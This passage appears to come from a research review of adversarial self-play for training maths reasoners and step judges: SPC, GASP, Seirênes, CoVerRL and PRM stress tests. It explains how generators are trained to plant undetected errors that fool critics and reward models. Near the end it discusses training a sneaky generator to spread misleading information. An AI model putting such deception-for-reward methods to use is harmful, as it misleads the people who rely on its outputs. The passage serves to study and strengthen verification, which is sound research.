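| With GPT-5 as the polluter | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Full GASP | 81.2 | 59.3 |

These scores cover the full benchmarks. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 98.2% and 92.8%, because they include only problems the model already solved reliably.

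The frozen polluter is close to the control that SPC and APRM lack, and training against it worked far less well than training against one that kept learning. But GPT-5 was not learning either, and the version trained against it scored within about three points of full GASP on both tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from good errors, whether or not the opponent adapts. GPT-5 also wrote the errors in the first test, which should favour the version trained against it, so full GASP's small lead there is mild evidence that an adaptive opponent helps.

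Qwen3-4B's accuracy on undamaged GSM8K problems also rose, from 77.2% to 82.9%. Li and colleagues don't compare this gain with the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, so extra training of any kind might explain it.

### Solving in spite of a misleading hint

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, leave the solution alone and add a misleading hint to the problem. Again one model plays both roles. It first attempts the problem eight times without a hint, then writes two hints and makes eight attempts with each. The hint's reward is the drop in success rate,

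p(without the hint) − p(with the hint).

If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the hint earns a reward of 0.5. If the model solves only one of eight without the hint, no hint can earn more than 0.125, so the reward favours problems that the model can usually solve. Every attempt also trains the solver, which earns a reward only for a correct final answer.

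SPC's completion check likewise compares success with and without the tampering, but it turns the comparison into a yes-or-no label, while Seirênes keeps the drop in success as a number. When the model solves a problem half the time, the reward for a harmless hint is typically off by about 0.25 by chance, but these errors average out. SPC can't average them out in the same way, because tampering that passes the check by luck gets a wrong label.

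The table gives average accuracy on seven test sets, including the AIME from 2024 to 2026 and other recent competitions. The ordinary methods are DAPO and Dr.GRPO, two variants of GRPO that had the same training budget as Seirênes. The table includes Dr.GRPO only for Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Before training | Best ordinary method | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
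| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

The gain over ordinary training is thus about 4 to 5.5 points, roughly half of the headline gains of 7 to 10. Extra attempts don't seem to explain it. In a 40-hour comparison on the same hardware, DAPO ended with lower accuracy on AIME 2025 than Seirênes, though both made 24 attempts per problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tested hints written before training, either by the same model or by Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets helped, but less than hints that changed as the solver improved. This seems to conflict with GASP, where an unchanging GPT-5 did almost as well as a learning polluter. The results may differ because GPT-5 kept writing new errors into the agent's latest solutions, while Gemini's hints were a fixed set that the solver could learn to ignore. Separating the effect of new material from that of an adapting opponent would require a strong fixed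 model that writes new hints throughout training.

Seirênes also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on altered MATH problems from 83.9% to 88.2%. That comparison leaves out DAPO, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the hints.

### Training a judge or training a solver

| Game | Attacker | Who answers | What settles the result | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC and APRM | generator that rewrites one step | critic or PRM | a check that the step is wrong, then the verdict | judge of steps |
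| Prover-verifier game | sneaky prover | small verifier | the final answer, then the verifier's score | judge of whole solutions, and a readable solver |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | none; an honest solver | discriminator | the final answer and the text's origin | solver |
| GASP | polluter | the same model, continuing the solution | the final answer | solver that repairs errors |
| Seirênes | writer of hints | the same model, solving the problem | the final answer | solver that resists distraction |

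The main advantage of settling a game by the final answer is that it avoids a problem in SPC, where a mislabelled step can train the critic to give a false verdict. GASP's agent only has to reach the right answer, which is worth learning whether or not the passage it is given is true.

The disadvantage is that only the trained model benefits. SPC's seven-billion-parameter critic improved the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-32B, a solver more than four times its size, without changing that solver. A model trained with Seirênes can't help another solver this way unless it can also judge solutions it didn't write.

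Models that are good at solving problems are not reliably good at judging solutions. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) observes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own solutions are correct, and describes separate training for that task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its judgement of its own answers, but training it to judge them improved its solving, on several benchmarks about as much as ordinary training. If training a model to judge single steps has the same effect, SPC's training may have made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a better solver, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

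GASP is a partial exception, since its solver became much better at finding and explaining errors on MR-GSM8K. The solver must notice a planted error to recover from it, and the repairs it imitates often identify the mistake, so this training is closer to judging than ordinary problem-solving. The evidence covers grade-school mathematics and a benchmark of code solutions, where scores also rose, but it is still the best sign that one game could train both skills without step labels.

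None of these papers compares the two approaches directly. One way to do so would be to train a critic with SPC and a solver with GASP from the same model, then test both at finding errors and at solving problems. It is also unknown whether a fixed budget improves results more when used on a critic for guided search or on training the solver with Seirênes. Nor is it known whether a step critic picks better answers than a whole-solution verifier trained on the same solutions.

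Published scores can't replace a direct comparison, even where two papers test the same solver on the same benchmark. On AIME 2024, the training method of Liu and colleagues improved the distilled R1 model's score, but SPC's critic did not. On MATH500, SPC's critic raised the score by 4.6 points and Liu and colleagues' method raised it by 0.5. But the model's baseline score on MATH500 differed by 6.6 points between the two papers, which is more than either method's gain on that test.

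## Do the results carry over to harder mathematics and stronger models?

SPC and APRM trained judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters on school and competition problems with known answers. Neither tested its judge on human-labelled proofs, so the evidence about proofs comes from other judges and training methods.

### Competition proofs by frontier models

The closest test is *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce benchmark based on 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. It contains 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as those asking for a proof, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, marking 1,080 correct and 780 wrong.

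A step is labelled correct only if it is both true and justified. Any step that builds on an earlier mistake is labelled wrong, even if it is otherwise faultless.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. The accuracy below is calculated as in SPC's tests, where guessing scores 50%, and the F1 is calculated as in the standard ProcessBench task.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy on steps | F1 for the first error |
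|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | critic | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | critic | 83.4 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | critic | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | critic | 70.6 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM | 64.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 55.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | critic | 48.8 | 16.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 38.5 | 8.4 |

Most of the open PRMs are close to chance or below it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 here, against 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, where the best recent models leave little room for improvement. The problems here are harder, the solvers are stronger and the standard of justification is higher, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop. The rule about later steps can't explain it, because this task concerns only the first error.

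Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Chen and colleagues trained into SPC's critic, is no better than a coin toss. Pandit and colleagues did not test SPC's critic itself, but the way its starting model fails is informative. They also report the harmonic mean of the two recalls. If m is the ordinary mean and h the harmonic mean, the recalls are

m ± √(m² − m·h).

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, m is 48.8% and h is 22.8%, so its two recalls are about 84% and 13%. Weak critics in this test accepted nearly every step, so the model presumably accepted 84% of correct steps and caught 13% of wrong ones. On the PRM800K pairs, the same model rejected most steps, both correct and wrong.

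SPC's training mainly reduced false alarms, but the main weakness of critics on frontier models' proofs is missed errors. This difference could come partly from the prompt, since SPC's critic judges one step at a time and the critics in Hard2Verify label a whole solution at once. Even so, SPC's 15-point gain on ProcessBench gives little reason to expect a similar gain on these proofs.

The missed errors are often gaps in justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point, then treated it as an identity between polynomials and matched their coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. It also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that applied a theorem about how multiples of a number spread out but left out one of the cases. These errors resemble the misapplied theorems that APRM's judge accepted.

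### Do judges keep up with solvers?

Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two best judges, both caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most often and Gemini's least often. SPC's critic was trained on planted errors and on solutions by small Llama and Qwen models, so a frontier solver would probably make subtler mistakes than the critic has seen.

Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful. They had each of the three solvers judge its own solutions, and on most problems the solver judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that a judge may not need to be as strong as the solver. But this test is easy to pass. A judge that accepts every step matches the solver's share of correct steps, and one that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones exceeds it.

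Reasoning longer about each judgement raised gpt-oss-120b's harmonic mean on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. SPC's critic may be at a disadvantage here, because GPT-4o removed most of the exploration from its training critiques. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than using a single judgement.

A majority vote is the wrong way to combine judgements if each one usually misses an error. Suppose a judge catches an error 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. Out of eight attempts, a majority will catch it only 6% of the time, but at least one will catch it 94% of the time. Rejecting a step whenever any attempt flags it does raise more false alarms. If each attempt wrongly rejects a correct step 5% of the time, at least one of the eight will do so 34% of the time.

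Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, combined judgements in this way, using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and rejecting a step if any of eight runs rejected it. They caught about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. An ordinary prompt caught about as many as their own method, which first rewrites a proof as separate modules that each state their assumptions and conclusion. However, the modules reduced false alarms. They also helped catch more errors in a harder set of 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later acknowledged.

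Models can already catch most errors in competition proofs without adversarial training. A new step critic would have to raise fewer false alarms or cost less to run.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

University-level proofs are harder to judge. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians assess 888 proofs written by language models, find the errors, and separate fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The researchers then tested eleven models as judges and gave each two scores, one for its verdicts alone and one for its verdicts and reasons together. For the second score, another model compared each judge's reasons with the mathematicians' analysis.

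| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The best overall score with reasons included, calculated as a harmonic mean across valid and invalid proofs, was 65.1. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best writer of undergraduate proofs but accepted most of the invalid ones, so a model that writes proofs well can still judge them poorly. These figures are probably worse than the models' everyday performance because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter judge, gave inconsistent verdicts.

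About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were not based on sound reasons. This makes SPC's reward look riskier for proofs, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

Kong and colleagues trained a judge with a different reward, based on how well its analysis agreed with an expert's. They started from Intern-S2-Preview and used about 2,000 expert annotations, plus 1,200 repaired proofs as extra examples of valid proofs. The finished judge accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks accept it. On proofs held back from training, it scored 82.1 on verdicts alone, well above GPT-5.5. A fairly small judge can therefore learn to assess advanced proofs, but this one learned from experts, whom self-play methods aim to rely on less.

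### Training without an answer key

SPC's completion check needs a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. One possible replacement is the model's own judgement. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests the limits of this approach. A model writes several solutions to a problem and judges each one several times. It then trains to prefer the solutions it consistently accepts over those it consistently rejects.

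Most of the experiments use logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Each puzzle has one exact solution, which the researchers used to score the results but kept out of the self-training. They also trained models on 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, after one round.

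| Training | Logic puzzles | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 75.8 |
| Puzzles, using its own verdicts | 40.7 | not reported |
| OpenThoughts3, using its own verdicts | 33.2 | 77.4 |
| Puzzles, using the exact solutions | 46.6 | not reported |

The model gained nearly 10 points on puzzles after training on puzzles, but only 1.6 on MATH500 after training on the open-ended prompts. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-ended questions allow many plausible but flawed arguments, which the model cannot reliably tell from sound ones. They say they cannot tell whether this or the change in the kind of problem explains the smaller gain, because the open-ended prompts have no answers to check the model's verdicts against.

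The contrast is also smaller than it looks. Gemma already solved three quarters of MATH500, so it had less room to improve. Measured by the share of failures removed, the gains are 14% on the puzzles and 7% on MATH500. The puzzle column is a fairer comparison because the test stays the same. Training on puzzles raised that score by 9.7 points, and training on open-ended prompts raised it by 2.2. But the puzzle-trained model had trained on the task being tested, so this doesn't show that exact solutions make the difference either.

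Larger models gained more from self-training, at least on the puzzles. When Gemma 3 12B also revised its solutions in response to its own criticism, its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, which was 87% of the gain from training on the exact solutions (53.6%). The corresponding share was 72% for the 4-billion-parameter model and zero for the one-billion-parameter model. Self-training seemed mostly to make the models more consistent, because the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right hardly changed.

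SPC has more help than these models, from human labels and an answer key, so the gap that Qi and colleagues found can't be used to predict how SPC performs as it stands. A similar gap could appear if SPC were adapted to proofs by replacing the answer key with a model's own verdicts.

### When generator and verifier share an error

Agreement is another substitute for an answer key. The solver attempts a problem many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, describe how this can reinforce a wrong answer. If ten attempts all fail but three give the same wrong answer, training wrongly rewards those three and correctly penalizes the other seven. The shared answer then becomes more common, and if all ten attempts come to give it, all ten are wrongly rewarded.

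Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of problems with a correct majority answer stayed near 70%.

In CoVerRL, the same model also acts as a verifier. It judges the solutions that reached the majority answer, and a problem stays in the training data only if the model accepts most of them. The verifier learns to accept solutions with the majority answer and reject those with the rarest answer. In the same setting, correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the share of correct majority answers rose from 75% to 88%. Across three small models, first attempts were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than with voting alone. When the model could revise the solutions it rejected, the gain was 4.7 to 5.9 points.

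The verifier can reject a wrong majority answer only if it has learned to recognise the error on problems where the majority is right. If the model makes the same mistake everywhere, training on majority answers leads the verifier to accept it.

The results suggest that the trained model still accepts many of its own wrong solutions to hard problems. On MATH500, the trained Qwen2.5-7B judged 86.5% of its own solutions correctly, up from 54.0%. It solved 76.8% of the problems at the first attempt, so accepting every solution would have scored about 77%. On AIME 2024, it solved only 14.6% at the first attempt, so rejecting every solution would have scored about 85%, but the model scored 58.8%. If the verdicts concern those first attempts, it accepted at least 31% of its wrong solutions, and 48% if it recognised all the right ones.

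SPC avoids this trap when it labels a step because it uses problems with known answers. It would lose that protection on problems without known answers, where the solver's errors are hardest to recognise.

### Facing a different opponent

A critic can also learn its opponent's habits instead of learning to find errors in general. SPC provides some evidence against this, because Critic-1 caught the trained generators' errors almost as often as those of the untrained generator it had learned from. But all three generators came from the same model and the same examples, and the two trained ones had learned from games against Critic-0. Chen and colleagues report no generator trained specifically to beat Critic-1 or Critic-2, a harder test that Kirchner and colleagues gave their verifiers.

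Results for other judges are less reassuring. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that leading open process reward models detect fluent writing more reliably than sound logic, which makes their scores risky to use as a training target.

Finding a judge's failures and training on them seems the obvious remedy. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, work out what such a collection can prove. They define the severity of a failure as the rise in a PRM's score when a right solution becomes wrong, and they sort possible failures into cells of similar cases. Suppose that after retraining, no failure in a share ρ of the cells has a severity above ε, and none in the remaining cells has a severity above M. Then the worst severity per cell averages at most

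ρ·ε + (1 − ρ)·M.

With ρ = 0.96, ε = 0.02 and M = 1, the average is at most about 0.06. Up to 4% of the cells could contain a failure more severe than 0.02, and one of those failures could have a severity of 1. This remains possible whenever ρ is below 1.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial set of 576 cells whose severities they knew. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the severity of the worst remaining failure at 0.95, and at 96% coverage it was still 0.62. In their test on real models, retraining cut the failure rate by half to three quarters, but the worst failure found became only 36% to 47% less severe.

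Even the guarantee about the average requires an upper limit on the severity of every failure in a covered cell. Finding one failure there and training on it does not establish that limit, and a new search that finds nothing is evidence for it but not proof. A guarantee about the worst case also requires a measure of distance between failures, a limit on how fast severity changes with that distance, and known failures close to every possible one. There is currently no clear way to define such a distance for errors in written mathematics.

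The same reasoning applies to SPC's planted errors. A low win rate measures only how often the critic misses one generator's errors. It does not limit how many errors a different generator, or a solver trained on the critic's verdicts, could get past the critic. Better models reduce this problem but do not remove it. In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that frontier judges still miss some planted errors, more often in research-level proofs than in Olympiad ones.

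### A generator trained to mislead

Chen and colleagues warn that someone could train a general sneaky generator to produce false and misleading information. SPC's own generator is poorly suited to this, since it only edits mathematical steps and usually fails even at that. The training method is the more serious risk, because a reward for undetected errors could be used on other subjects.

They reply that research on attacks can also make models more robust, and that a general critic could help review false information online. This is plausible, but SPC does not test it. Most claims online have no answer key, so training a critic on them would require another way to establish which are false. Someone who wants to mislead people has less need for such a method, because a generator can learn what readers believe without learning what is true.
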